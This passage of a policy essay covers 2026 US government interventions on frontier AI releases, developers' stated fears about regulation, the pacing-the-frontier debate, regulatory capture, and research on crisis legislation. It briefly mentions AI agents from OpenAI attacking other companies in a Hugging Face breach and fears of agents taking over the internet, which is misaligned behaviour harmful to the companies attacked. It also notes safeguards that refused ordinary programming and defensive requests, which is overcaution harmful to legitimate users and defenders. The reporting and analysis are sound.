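Some observers thought the security concern was a pretext. Trump's advisers had attacked Anthropic for months. Sacks had called the company "woke" and accused it of frightening people to get rules that suited it. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser on AI, couldn't tell whether the order was a legal attack on Anthropic or "extreme national-security hawkery". He found it absurd that a government willing to sell advanced AI chips to China would bar the British from an American model. Allies of the administration denied that the Pentagon feud had played a part.

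Others thought Anthropic had brought this on itself by saying that Mythos was too dangerous for the public, since officials then believed it. This criticism is a little unfair, because Anthropic had also spent months building safeguards for the public version. But Anthropic's warning probably explains why an official with no technical background would find the Amazon report alarming.

The strongest evidence against a purely political motive is that the government restricted OpenAI two weeks later over similar abilities. Bessent, who took Amazon's complaint, was also one of the officials on better terms with Anthropic. But the government sent OpenAI a request and Anthropic a legal order. If Anthropic had already refused a similar request, that would explain the difference without politics. The feud may well have made Anthropic quicker to refuse and the government quicker to punish, and Anthropic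 had little reason to trust an informal request from a government it was suing.

### How Fable came back

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and agencies. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. Anthropic had first made several promises about security, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

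Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also refused more ordinary programming requests. It also promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, quick warnings about serious misuse, staff to work on government priorities, and computing power for government tests. Anthropic, Amazon and other companies began drafting a common scale for how serious a bypass is. The draft scale is based on how much a bypass adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it.

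A scale like that would have been useful on 12 June, because the two sides had no agreed way to decide whether the Amazon finding was serious. By Anthropic's assessment, the finding would have scored low on the first measure. Officials might still have disagreed, but they would have had to say which part they disputed.

### OpenAI's limited release

In late June, as OpenAI was preparing GPT-5.6, two White House offices asked it to give the model only to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source told Axios that the reason for the request was the model's "Mythos-like" abilities, and that OpenAI had been discussing the release with officials since before the Fable shutdown.

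OpenAI agreed. When it announced the preview on 26 June in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), it said this kind of access process shouldn't become "the long-term default" because the process kept the best tools from people who needed them, including those defending computer systems. The model was not in the most dangerous class by OpenAI's own standards. It had found flaws in two web browsers but hadn't turned them into a complete working attack by itself.

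To get customers approved, OpenAI sent their names to the government, and the government responded. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) report in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that critics complained the process had no published criteria and no way to appeal. A rejected customer might never find out why. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared the model for a broad launch, after about twelve days of restriction.

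### Voluntary review or licensing?

In early August, roughly on time, the agencies finished the framework that the June order required, but the administration declined to publish it. Several senators wrote to ask what was in it. Keeping the hacking test secret makes sense, because a developer could train a model to do well on it and an attacker could learn from it. Those concerns don't apply to the rest of the framework, such as how the government chooses trusted partners or what a developer can do if it disagrees with a decision.

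Critics from different political camps called the result de facto licensing. *What Should Be Done* (2026), published by the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, complains that nobody knows how to qualify. Even the administration didn't seem to know what precautions would make it comfortable with the release of a model as capable as Mythos. The Center for American Progress worries more about favouritism. A president could secretly give one political party early access to a powerful model before an election, or delay one company's release while approving that of a rival in which his family had invested. These cases are hypothetical, but unpublished rules would make such favouritism hard to detect.

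In *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, Reddy explains how the voluntary scheme in the June order could become compulsory in practice, even if its text never changes. The test for whether a model is covered is classified, so developers have to approach the government to find out. The government also helps choose who gets early access, so taking part can become a commercial advantage. Developers could instead ignore the framework because nothing forces them to come forward, but Reddy thinks this is unlikely after what happened to Anthropic.

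The label "licensing" seems fair for models with exceptional hacking ability, though the evidence comes from only two companies. The simplest test of whether a permit is compulsory is what happens to a company that goes ahead without one. If the officials' account of June is accurate, Anthropic went ahead without one and lost its product within days. If Anthropic was never clearly asked, the shutdown is weaker evidence of what happens to a company that refuses, but every other developer still learned what the government was prepared to do.

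The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. It objects to one president being able to decide alone and in secret, so it wants Congress to write the power into law with limits.

The September accord between Trump and six AI companies is also voluntary and covers board oversight as well as audits, as Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed that they "will aim to" have independent board committees review their compliance by the end of January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Because this is only an aim, a company that missed the date would not be breaking the law.

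### The encryption scare in December

The government's next sudden move concerned research inside the companies. In July Anthropic had announced that Mythos Preview had found better attacks on two encryption methods, one of which had been deliberately weakened. Neither finding affected any system in use. By late November rumours were spreading that AI might soon break the encryption that protects the internet.

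*The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes the confusing week that followed. On Monday 30 November, Anthropic announced a theoretical attack on post-quantum encryption, which is designed to withstand future quantum computers that could break many of today's codes. Independent cryptographers said the attack wasn't practical. On Wednesday, the NSA urged everyone to move immediately to the same post-quantum encryption, because AI companies had privately told it about weaknesses in some of the older methods.

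The same day, the NSA and two other government offices said that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Eight technology companies backed the call to upgrade encryption. The Associated Press' *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026) reports that Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare, wrote that he had been briefed and said, "Yes, it's a big deal. No, we can't give you all the details yet." Bitcoin, which relies on encryption, fell sharply, and shares in cybersecurity companies soared.

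The *New York Times* then reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to suspend their cryptography research. According to heise's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*, the work could have continued under the request only in small teams that coordinated closely with the agency. Ollie Whitehouse, a senior British cybersecurity official, confirmed that there had been a new and valid discovery.

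On 5 December the two rivals replied in a rare joint statement, which Anthropic (2026) published. Researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some current encryption while testing unreleased models. They had promptly told the government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. The weaknesses did not affect the American post-quantum standards and were unrelated to the attack that Anthropic had just published. Both companies planned to move their own systems to the new encryption by mid-2027, years earlier than they had intended.

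The companies announced no pause and argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. AFP's *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) took this as apparent confirmation that the tests were continuing. But the companies had restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods and the exact dates, and they were strengthening safeguards to keep their models from helping with new attacks. They seem to have accepted much of the secrecy while turning down the pause.

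The government responded more gently than in June, although the discovery was probably far more serious than the Fable bypass. This was perhaps partly because the companies had come forward themselves and the government needed them to explain what they had found. The government also had less to gain from an order, because Commerce could take a product off the market but nobody could recall a piece of mathematics that two groups had found independently.

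Secrecy was also easier to defend this time, because publishing the details could help attackers before people had upgraded. But it meant outsiders had to take the reassurance on trust. The companies had an interest in continuing their research, and the NSA breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones, so neither was a neutral judge of how much work should stop.

### How closely did 2026 follow the scenario?

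Long government inattention is the part of the Sputnik-like scenario that least fits the events of 2026. The government had been testing Anthropic's models with the company for nearly two years, so it had people who understood them. In 2026 cabinet secretaries became involved, and they sometimes acted before their own specialists had a process ready. The White House was also losing AI advisers that June.

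The Fable order followed a private complaint from one large company to a cabinet secretary, and public pressure had little to do with it. As after Sputnik, alarm inside the government was enough to prompt action. Such alarm can arise with even less warning because outsiders don't see it coming.

Most of the damage came from using a law written for other purposes. Officials were apparently worried about one set of safeguards, but export law gave them a way to exclude foreigners, so they used it. They knew, or could at least have guessed, that Americans would lose access as well. Under a law designed for such problems, they might have ordered Anthropic to fix the safeguards within a week and kept the model running. This is decent evidence for preparing suitable powers in advance. It is weaker evidence that haste alone leads to bad decisions, since a careful official with the same powers would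 also have had few good options.

The government barely mobilised. Congress spent heavily after Sputnik, whereas the June order required agencies to work within their existing budgets. AI companies were already spending enormous sums, so a government had less to add. The US also had no rival's success to respond to.

The fear that governments can't undo hasty measures looks half right. The Commerce Department reversed its formal order in eighteen days, which is unusually fast for a regulator correcting a mistake. The informal practice of asking Washington before releasing a powerful model has lasted longer. It has no expiry date and no statute behind it that Congress could repeal.

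## What do frontier developers fear, and how far does their conduct bear it out?

Frontier developers have expressed several fears about government action on AI. Anthropic has stated the one closest to the Sputnik-like scenario, which is that governments will wait too long and then write bad rules in a hurry. Since 2025, it has mostly acted as if it believes this. It is less believable that OpenAI and Meta share this fear, because both resisted early bills.

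### Rules that burden without protecting

In October 2024 Anthropic's *The case for targeted regulation* urged governments to act on AI within eighteen months. It warned that delay could lead to "poorly-designed, knee-jerk regulation" that slows progress and still fails to prevent the dangers. Models were improving fast, and the best score on one test of real programming problems had risen from about 2 percent to 49 percent in a year.

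Anthropic wanted developers to publish their safety policies and test results, with some way for outsiders to check them. It also wanted incentives for developers to make those policies good, and rules simple enough to understand. It thought one of the worst outcomes would be for people to associate the rules that prevent catastrophes with burdensome or illogical ones. On this view, a bad law does harm itself and also discredits better laws that might have followed.

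The eighteen months ran out at the end of April 2026. By then California's SB 53 was in force, requiring large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. New York had passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, which would take effect in 2027. These were roughly the disclosure rules Anthropic wanted. The European Union had rules for general-purpose models but couldn't yet fine anyone for breaking them. Congress had passed nothing comparable, and in December 2025 Trump had signed an order to hamper state AI laws, as The Irish Times (2026) reported.

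Anthropic unveiled Mythos three weeks before the deadline, and the Commerce Department's letter about Fable came six weeks after it. The forecast was good, although Anthropic made both models and so had some control over the timing. It was less accurate about the form of the response, since officials improvised with existing powers and Congress passed no new law.

Other developers may well share this fear, but that is an inference. OpenAI came closest to expressing it in June 2026, when it objected to government-approved access, but it was complaining about a process already under way.

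### Powers that governments keep

Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, gave the clearest warning about permanent powers in a June 2024 essay on the language model GPT-2. He was working at OpenAI in 2019 when it held back the full model for fear of misuse. Five years later, anyone could train a similar model for about $20. Clark concluded that people who forecast AI risks may be right about what will happen but are bad at judging when, on what scale and how severely.

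Clark therefore thought such forecasts were a risky basis for giving governments power. The programmer Simon Willison quotes his explanation: "Policy is a ratchet and things tend to accrete over time." On this view, whatever power a government receives today is the least it will have in future. *gpt2 five years on* quotes a longer extract, in which he adds that the more a proposal focuses on risk, the more power it tends to give a regulator. He preferred to push a couple of ideas that would be good in any future.

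This was a warning against acting too early on a guess, and within five months Clark's company was warning against acting too late. The two positions are compatible if the early measures are small, such as disclosure rules. But together they leave little time when action would be neither too early nor too late, and a company that disliked a bill could nearly always object to it on one ground or the other.

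Clark offered to "guarantee" that nobody would get such powers back, which was too strong, since Trump cancelled Biden's AI order with a signature. The informal release reviews of 2026 fit the warning better because they outlasted the orders that started them. In July 2026 Clark nonetheless signed a letter asking the US government to help develop ways of slowing all frontier AI development, and the ability to do that would be an enormous power. Presumably he now thinks the danger from AI justifies the risk of giving the government that power.

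### Arbitrary control and nationalisation

Amodei's June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* asked Congress to let the government block dangerous models, but only for four specific risks and with "protective measures against political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". It also warned that a government could use AI to entrench itself, for instance with an army of drones that would obey orders human soldiers might refuse.

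Anthropic's conduct is stronger evidence of the fear of government control than of any other fear. It fought the Pentagon over contract terms and lost its government business as a result, while OpenAI signed a military contract. OpenAI was apparently either less worried about government control or more willing to accept it.

There is less evidence that developers fear nationalisation. By April 2026 Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Alex Karp, who runs the defence software company Palantir, had all spoken publicly about the possibility. Several senators had proposed bills directing federal agencies to study it, and lawyers for the biggest AI companies were following the subject. It is an inference that the companies fear a takeover. Most founders would surely hate to lose control, but a government project could bring money, electricity and protection from spies.

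### A race that governments lead

The fear that governments will race recklessly comes mainly from employees. The best-known example is Alex Zhao's July 2026 comparison with the Manhattan Project. Jason Wolfe, also at OpenAI, wrote that month that competition rewards "whichever company or country is willing to move fastest and accept the most risk". Their colleague Micah Carroll thought that probably no nation would win an international race to the bottom.

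Their employers' policies can make such a race more likely, because Beijing can easily see a proposal for avoiding a race as an attempt to win it. Anthropic has lobbied for years to keep advanced chips out of China, and Amodei's plan for slowing AI down includes tighter chip controls. Alberto Romero writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that China's state-run *Global Times* called the plan an attempt to curb Chinese AI.

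### Anger at data centers

In his June essay, Amodei called hostility to data centers "largely a symbol or outlet for broader economic anxieties about AI". He expected worries about jobs to keep coming out indirectly unless society dealt with them openly. Anthropic has promised to cover any electricity price increases that its data centers cause.

Amodei didn't say that he feared a hasty ban on data centers, so that fear is also an inference, though a safe one to make about any company that needs more of them. The diagnosis that opposition to data centers reflects something deeper is a little convenient, because a person whose electricity bill has gone up, or who doesn't want a data center next door, is objecting to the data center itself.

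### Did the companies resist early rules?

A company that fears late, clumsy regulation should welcome decent early regulation. Critics argue that most developers opposed it, and their argument is mostly the stronger one.

In May 2023 Altman told Congress that regulation was "essential". The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, points out that fifteen months later OpenAI was lobbying against SB 1047. This California bill covered only models costing more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write safety plans, keep the ability to shut a model down, and answer in court if their carelessness led to a catastrophe. OpenAI said that the bill might slow progress and that national security was a federal matter. Google and Meta also objected. Musk, who owned the AI company xAI, said California should probably pass the bill.

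Anthropic first asked for changes to the bill, and legislators made many of them. On 21 August 2024, it wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but said it wasn't certain. The AI Now Institute calls this waffling. Eight Democratic members of Congress also wrote to Newsom to oppose the bill, and he vetoed it at the end of September.

Anthropic's warning about the closing window came a month after the veto. Anthropic explained that SB 1047 had been good overall but imperfect, and hadn't won over enough of the people it affected. This has some merit, since a company can want a law without supporting every bill. But the bill lacked support partly because other AI companies were fighting it, and Anthropic's lukewarm praise can't have helped much.

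The companies' responses to the next bills are a fair test of the explanation. Anthropic backed SB 53 in California, the RAISE Act in New York and a similar law in Illinois. In June 2025 Amodei also opposed a proposal in Congress to stop states from enforcing AI laws for ten years, which the Senate then removed by 99 votes to 1. OpenAI had asked the White House that March to shield developers from state laws. Anthropic's conduct supports the explanation, but not fully, because the state laws it backed mostly required disclosures it was already making and were much milder than SB 1047.

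Lobbying disclosures are of limited use here because they record how much a company spent and on which subjects, but not which side it took. In 2024 OpenAI reported spending about $1.8 million on federal lobbying and Anthropic about $0.7 million. Meta spent about $24 million, but much of that concerned social media.

Election spending is more revealing. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, helped fund Leading the Future, a political group that began in 2025 with more than $100 million and campaigned against a sponsor of the RAISE Act. His donation was personal, not company policy, but legislators would almost certainly have noticed the connection. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group that supports candidates who want AI safeguards.

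### What they asked for in 2026

By mid-July 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published proposals for regulation, and all three wanted outsiders to test frontier models before release. Axios noted that the proposals came out within five weeks, the same period in which the US government restricted Anthropic's models and then OpenAI's.

They differed over enforcement. Amodei's agency would have blocking power from the first day, whereas reviews by Hassabis's standards body would start as voluntary and could later become a condition for selling a model. Altman's forum would pressure countries and companies through their access to frontier models and markets.

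The timing fits the fear of arbitrary control, since a company that has watched officials improvise has good reason to prefer written rules. It fits equally well with the less flattering explanation that companies want to help write the rules once some regulation looks unavoidable.

Employees went further on 28 July with an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They didn't ask anyone to slow down yet, though people often describe the letter as a call for a slowdown. They were worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their successors. They thought progress might become too fast to understand or control, and that no company or country would slow down alone.

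On the first day, 1,134 people signed the letter, 267 of them anonymously, according to a copy of the list in akrolsmir (2026), *Pacing the Frontier*. The total later passed 1,300. The signers included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and the head of AI safety at Google DeepMind. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter as companies, and Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped word it, Axios reported.

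Of the five companies, Anthropic had the largest share of signers. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, relays a count of 546 at Anthropic, 350 at OpenAI and 199 at Google and its AI lab, or about 10, 3 and 2 percent of their staff based on rough LinkedIn totals. Many senior people signed, so the percentages probably understate the letter's support among those who matter most. Still, the great majority of employees didn't sign, whatever their reasons.

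The letter is good evidence that people inside these companies want preparation before a crisis. Dean Ball, the former Trump adviser, who was by then at OpenAI, signed it. He didn't know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary but thought it negligent to have no plan for one. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signers, told Nolan that they didn't want a pause but were worried about how the technology was advancing (*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

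In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for a slowdown. Amodei argued that the pause proposed in 2023 had made little sense because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones, and he compared it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026, he argued, the models were capable enough to learn from, and AI was speeding up its own development.

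The essay's other reason was the Hugging Face breach. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months, a more capable group of agents with the same faults could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thought that even an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the risk. The plan had three parts:

- Each developer would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Associated Press' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026) reported that at Anthropic this would include desks, badges and company laptops.
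- Developers in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. They would need a waiver from antitrust law, which normally stops competitors from making such agreements.
- Democratic governments would try to reach agreements with China and other authoritarian states.

Amodei wanted governments to require all this, but thought laws might come too slowly. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that companies should therefore start setting standards voluntarily while legislators worked. That is a sensible response to a slow Congress, but it also lets the companies write the first version of the standards.

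### Five companies, several positions

| Company | SB 1047 in 2024 | July 2026 letter | Amodei's September 2026 essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Hesitant support after changes | Endorsed it | Its chief executive's own plan |
| OpenAI | Opposed | Endorsed it | Altman agreed and promised to admit evaluators |
| Google DeepMind | Google objected | Senior staff signed | Hassabis supported it |
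| Meta | Objected | Chief scientist signed, but Zuckerberg attacked "doom" | Not among the early supporters |
| xAI | Musk supported the bill | Conspicuously absent | Musk called Amodei "right" |

Meta's leadership has been the most consistent opponent of tight control. On the day Meta's chief scientist signed the pacing letter, Mark Zuckerberg complained that rival labs' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom" and said that controlling AI tightly would mean "abandoning our values". The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that Meta had joined Nvidia and Microsoft days earlier in a letter defending open-weight models. Meta seems to fear any restriction, however carefully governments design it.

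Musk's position is the hardest to determine. He backed SB 1047, but his company, now part of SpaceX, was absent from the July letter. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*, an opinion column, says that in August the heads of Meta, Nvidia and Musk's company telephoned Trump and stopped a plan for an industry self-regulator, arguing that it would entrench the three leading labs. The column gives no source for this, so it deserves some caution. Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* reported that in September Musk publicly agreed with Amodei and reposted one of his own old warnings. Musk's views on AI risk may be sincere, but they may also depend on which company a rule would help.

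Google DeepMind falls between Anthropic and Meta. Hassabis wants testing that starts out voluntary, and many of his researchers want the option to slow down, but their company objected to SB 1047. Altman has changed his position the most. He asked for rules in 2023, fought one in 2024, and asked for rules again in 2026. The breach by OpenAI's models seems to have shaken him, though it also gave him a strong reason to look cooperative.

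### Would the rules shut out rivals?

The oldest objection to companies that ask for regulation is regulatory capture, in which an industry gets control of the rules meant to restrain it. In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually acquire regulation and run it for their own benefit. After Amodei's September essay, Trump called fear of AI a "hoax" and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought rules that would bankrupt them. Stigler would have said they never had, because industry leaders seek rules that would bankrupt others instead.

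Large developers already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts needed for a complicated certification process, while a start-up would have to pay for them before it had much revenue. Reason's *This AI Company Wants Washington To Keep Its Competitors Off the Market* made this complaint in 2025, when Amodei opposed the ban on state laws. A policy researcher at the Cato Institute told the magazine that fifty different state transparency laws would be burdensome and might make models harder to understand.

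The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* goes further and compares pacing to price-fixing. AI companies lose enormous sums because each has to keep training bigger models or fall behind. If they agreed to slow down together, they could all cut spending without fear that a rival would overtake them. The antitrust waiver would make the agreement legal, and the evaluators would catch anyone who cheated. The article compares this to American railways, which wanted published rates partly to stop cartel members from secretly undercutting each other.

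Rules on dangerous models might also fall hardest on open-weight developers, since nobody can recall a model after its release. The magazine points out that when Hugging Face was breached, it couldn't use Anthropic's models to analyse the attack because their safeguards blocked the requests, so it used an open Chinese model, GLM. If rules had driven such models off the market, Hugging Face would have found it harder to defend itself.

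Anthropic has a decent reply to the complaint about start-ups. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the rules Anthropic proposed in June would cover only developers that train models with more than 10^25 computing operations and either have over $500 million in AI revenue or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. A company of that size can afford auditors. The thresholds do less for an ambitious challenger, which would become subject to all the rules just as it became a threat to the leaders.

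Anthropic has also turned down some of the protection that a company trying to capture its regulator would want. In his second essay on pacing, on 30 November, Amodei said states should remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas and that obeying a federal AI law shouldn't protect a developer from lawsuits. Zvi Mowshowitz strongly agreed on both points in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. SB 813, a California bill from 2025, is much closer to what Stigler would have expected an industry to ask for, because it would have let AI companies use a safety certificate to defend themselves in court.

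The New Indian Express offers another defence, that companies don't usually capture a regulator that is punishing them, as the Pentagon was punishing Anthropic. But a company in trouble with one department has good reason to want a friendlier body in charge.

The charge seems strongest against the antitrust waiver. Antitrust law exists to prevent private agreements on how fast to improve products, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether such an agreement was meant to improve safety or save money. Rules that bind all large developers, by contrast, can be made public and reviewed by a court. Amodei asked for a narrow waiver covering certain safety conversations, so much would depend on who else was present. The other proposals could also help incumbents, but so do aviation rules, which few people want to abolish.

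### Could they just stop?

The former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky wrote about the pacing letter, "It is their company. They could just stop." David Sacks argued similarly in September that the leading companies needed no permission to slow down, and that the threat of lawsuits already gave them a reason to make safe products.

The developers answer that stopping alone would let a less careful developer take the lead. This is partly an excuse, but competition does work that way, and they give it as their reason for wanting a rule that binds everyone. The argument about lawsuits also has a gap. OpenAI's agents attacked other companies, not OpenAI's customers, so customers had little reason to leave. A lawsuit also comes after the harm, and no company could pay for a catastrophe.

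Developers have slowed down a little on their own. OpenAI paused its model training after the breach. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), which accuses Amodei of self-interest, quotes a post in which he says Anthropic has delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and safety. Six weeks is a significant delay in this industry, but it is short compared with the year or two that he thinks safety research needs.

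Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, believes that Amodei is sincere but puts his ambitions ahead of his worries, since he was "not worried enough to delay going public". Anthropic went public in November. OpenAI delayed its offering until the following year, citing safety, though The American Conservative suspects that its growing losses were part of the reason.

### Who decides what counts as careful?

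Karpf mainly objects that a company can't judge how careful it is. Amodei compared his embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors are there because the government requires it, under threat of heavy fines. A company that invites evaluators in can also ask them to leave.

Money makes this worse. Karpf has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. Evaluators who do similar work alongside the company's staff for a fifth of the pay will eventually apply for a job there, and may hesitate to annoy their future employer. If the company pays them equally well, they already depend on it. Karpf compares such evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

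The field is also small enough for personal ties to matter. Amodei named METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, as a possible evaluator. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but The American Conservative notes that part of its funding comes from Open Philanthropy. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, who is Amodei's sister. Anthropic has since hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. This avoids the family connection but gives the evaluator a large financial tie to Anthropic.

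None of this proves that an evaluator has hidden anything. Some of the most alarming details of the Hugging Face breach came from METR's investigation. But that was OpenAI's accident, and an evaluator can more easily be frank about a company when it doesn't depend on that company for access.

Amodei has largely accepted the principle behind Karpf's objection. His first essay asked governments to require embedded evaluators at every frontier developer, and his second said that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. Karpf is a little unfair to say that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself, though it will keep doing so until Congress acts.

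Mowshowitz calls the promise of employee-like access excellent but says that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has fully delivered it so far. The companies have trade secrets to protect, and letting outsiders see everything proved expensive and annoying. He also notes that Anthropic wrote one safety document to satisfy SB 53 and kept a separate one that it treats as its real policy. If the developer that has asked most loudly for outside scrutiny does this, a less willing one could probably satisfy a disclosure law without changing much.

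## Are laws written in a crisis worse than laws written in calm?

Legislators usually write crisis laws with less information and debate than other laws, and these laws tend to be bigger. It is much less clear that they are worse. After shocks in finance, medicine, nuclear power and counterterrorism, the quality of a law seems to have depended more on what existed before the shock than on how fast the law passed. Many rules that experts wanted also failed to pass in quiet years, so without a hasty law there would often have been no law.

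### Romano's iron law

Roberta Romano, a professor at Yale Law School, has made the best-known case against crisis legislation, meaning law passed soon after a shock and because of it. Her "iron law" of American financial regulation has four steps, as *Further Assessment of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation* sets them out:

1. Congress passes major financial laws because of crises, when nobody knows much about what went wrong.
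2. It therefore adopts ready-made measures that often fit the problem badly.
3. The laws inevitably contain mistakes, because financial markets keep changing in ways nobody can predict.
4. The mistakes last, because the American system makes it hard to revise or repeal anything.

Romano doesn't think legislators are foolish to act quickly, because voters and reporters can easily understand "doing something", while a politician who wants to wait for a proper investigation looks uncaring. In *Regulating in the Dark and a Postscript Assessment of the Iron Law* (2014), she uses Kingdon's account of policy windows to explain where the measures come from. A Congress in a hurry adopts existing proposals, which their promoters often designed to solve a different problem.

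Romano's main example is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which followed accounting scandals at Enron and other large companies. The Act required committees of independent directors to oversee audits, limited the other services that auditors could sell to their clients, and made auditors vouch for each company's internal financial controls. Romano found little evidence in the research of the time that such measures prevent audit failures. Congress had copied the rule on internal controls from a 1991 banking law, apparently without anyone asking what it would cost small companies outside banking. The smallest companies got an exemption eight years later in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which was itself a response to the 2008 financial crisis.

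Dodd-Frank is 848 pages long, while the main banking law of 1933 had 37. It required agencies to write 400 rules, and by its first anniversary they had missed 104 deadlines. Romano suspects that leaving the rules to agencies suited members of Congress, who could take credit if the rules worked and blame the agencies if they didn't. The Act also left out Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the mortgage companies at the centre of the crisis, which had powerful allies.

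Romano later tested part of the theory in *Are There Empirical Foundations for the Iron Law of Financial Regulation?* (2024), which compares 25 important banking laws from 1927 to 2010. Congress passed ten of them during a financial crisis or within two years of its end, and the other fifteen in calmer times. The average crisis law contained 1,220 words that bind companies, such as "shall" and "must", compared with 339 in the average calm law. The average crisis law also had almost three times as many conditional words, such as "if" and "unless", which Romano counts as a sign of complexity. Her newest paper, *The Crisis-Driven Politics of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation*, finds that crisis laws often passed without a hearing on the bill and under rules that limited amendments.

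This is fairly good evidence that crisis laws are larger and get less scrutiny. But the ten laws come from only three crises, and one very long statute like Dodd-Frank can raise the average a lot. Word counts also don't measure whether a law's requirements are sensible. Romano accepts this and says that more regulation isn't necessarily bad policy.

Her own work also gives a strong reason not to blame haste. Since the 1980s, banking regulators from the richest countries have negotiated common rules called the Basel accords. They spent six years on the second, from 1998 to 2004. They were experts, the press mostly ignored them, and no crisis in their own banks was forcing them to hurry. Yet the accords treated mortgages and mortgage-backed securities as especially safe, which encouraged banks around the world to hold large amounts of the same assets shortly before their value collapsed. More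 time may not produce a much better rule if nobody understands where the danger is.

### Coffee's reply

John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia, agrees that big financial reforms tend to follow crashes but draws nearly the opposite lesson. *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (Coffee, 2012) starts from the economist Mancur Olson's theory of why small groups often beat large ones in politics. Millions of investors each have a little to gain from safer banks, so few of them will spend time or money on lobbying. Banks are few and rich, and each has a lot at stake, so they usually win.

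A crisis briefly changes this, because an ambitious politician can make a career out of organising angry voters. When the anger fades, the banks start winning again. Agencies write weaker rules than Congress intended and enforce them half-heartedly, and eventually Congress repeals parts of the law. Coffee calls this cycle the "Regulatory Sine Curve". He argues that reformers who wait for calm get nothing, because their opponents are strongest then.

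*The retreat from systemic risk regulation* (Coffee, 2018) describes how regulators and Congress had already weakened Dodd-Frank considerably. The Act required regulators to restrict pay that rewards bankers for taking risks, but eight years later they hadn't adopted a rule. Regulators had also relaxed the limits on banks' trading with their own money. Congress had raised the asset threshold at which a bank automatically faces the strictest supervision from $50 billion to $250 billion. Coffee thought the old threshold was probably too low and the new one perhaps too high. In March 2023 Silicon Valley Bank, which had about $209 billion in assets, collapsed within days, and the Federal Reserve's own review partly blamed the looser approach.

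Coffee calls preventing a banking collapse a "political orphan". Cautious lending annoys borrowers as well as banks, and nobody can point to a crisis that didn't happen. Rules to prevent AI catastrophes could easily have the same trouble keeping supporters, since people would notice a delayed product more than an avoided disaster.

Professor Coffee says the flaws in crisis laws usually disappear quickly. Professor Romano answers that fixing the internal-controls rule took eight years and an act of Congress. She also argues that investors are not helpless between crises, because unions, public pension funds and trial lawyers lobby all the time, and businesses often disagree among themselves. She thinks Coffee contradicts himself by saying that agencies both give in to industry and repair bad laws. Those two claims don't quite contradict each other, because companies lobby against whatever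 costs them money, which can include a law's mistakes as well as its best parts.

Romano's data seem to count against the sine curve, because the number of binding words in federal banking regulations has risen for a century with only a few short dips. But her series ends in 2015, before the 2018 rollback, and changing "$50 billion" to "$250 billion" doesn't remove any binding words. Her data and the sine curve may both be right, with the rules growing longer as their force weakens. That leaves companies with the paperwork and the public with less protection than it was promised.

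Both also probably exaggerate how much lawmaking depends on crises. Ohlrogge (2022), in *Financial Crises and Legislation*, ranked laws by how often other documents cite them, much as a search engine ranks pages. The claim that Congress passes major laws only in crises fitted securities laws well but banking laws far less well. Most of the banking laws on Romano's own list weren't passed in crises either.

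### Four shocks and the laws that followed

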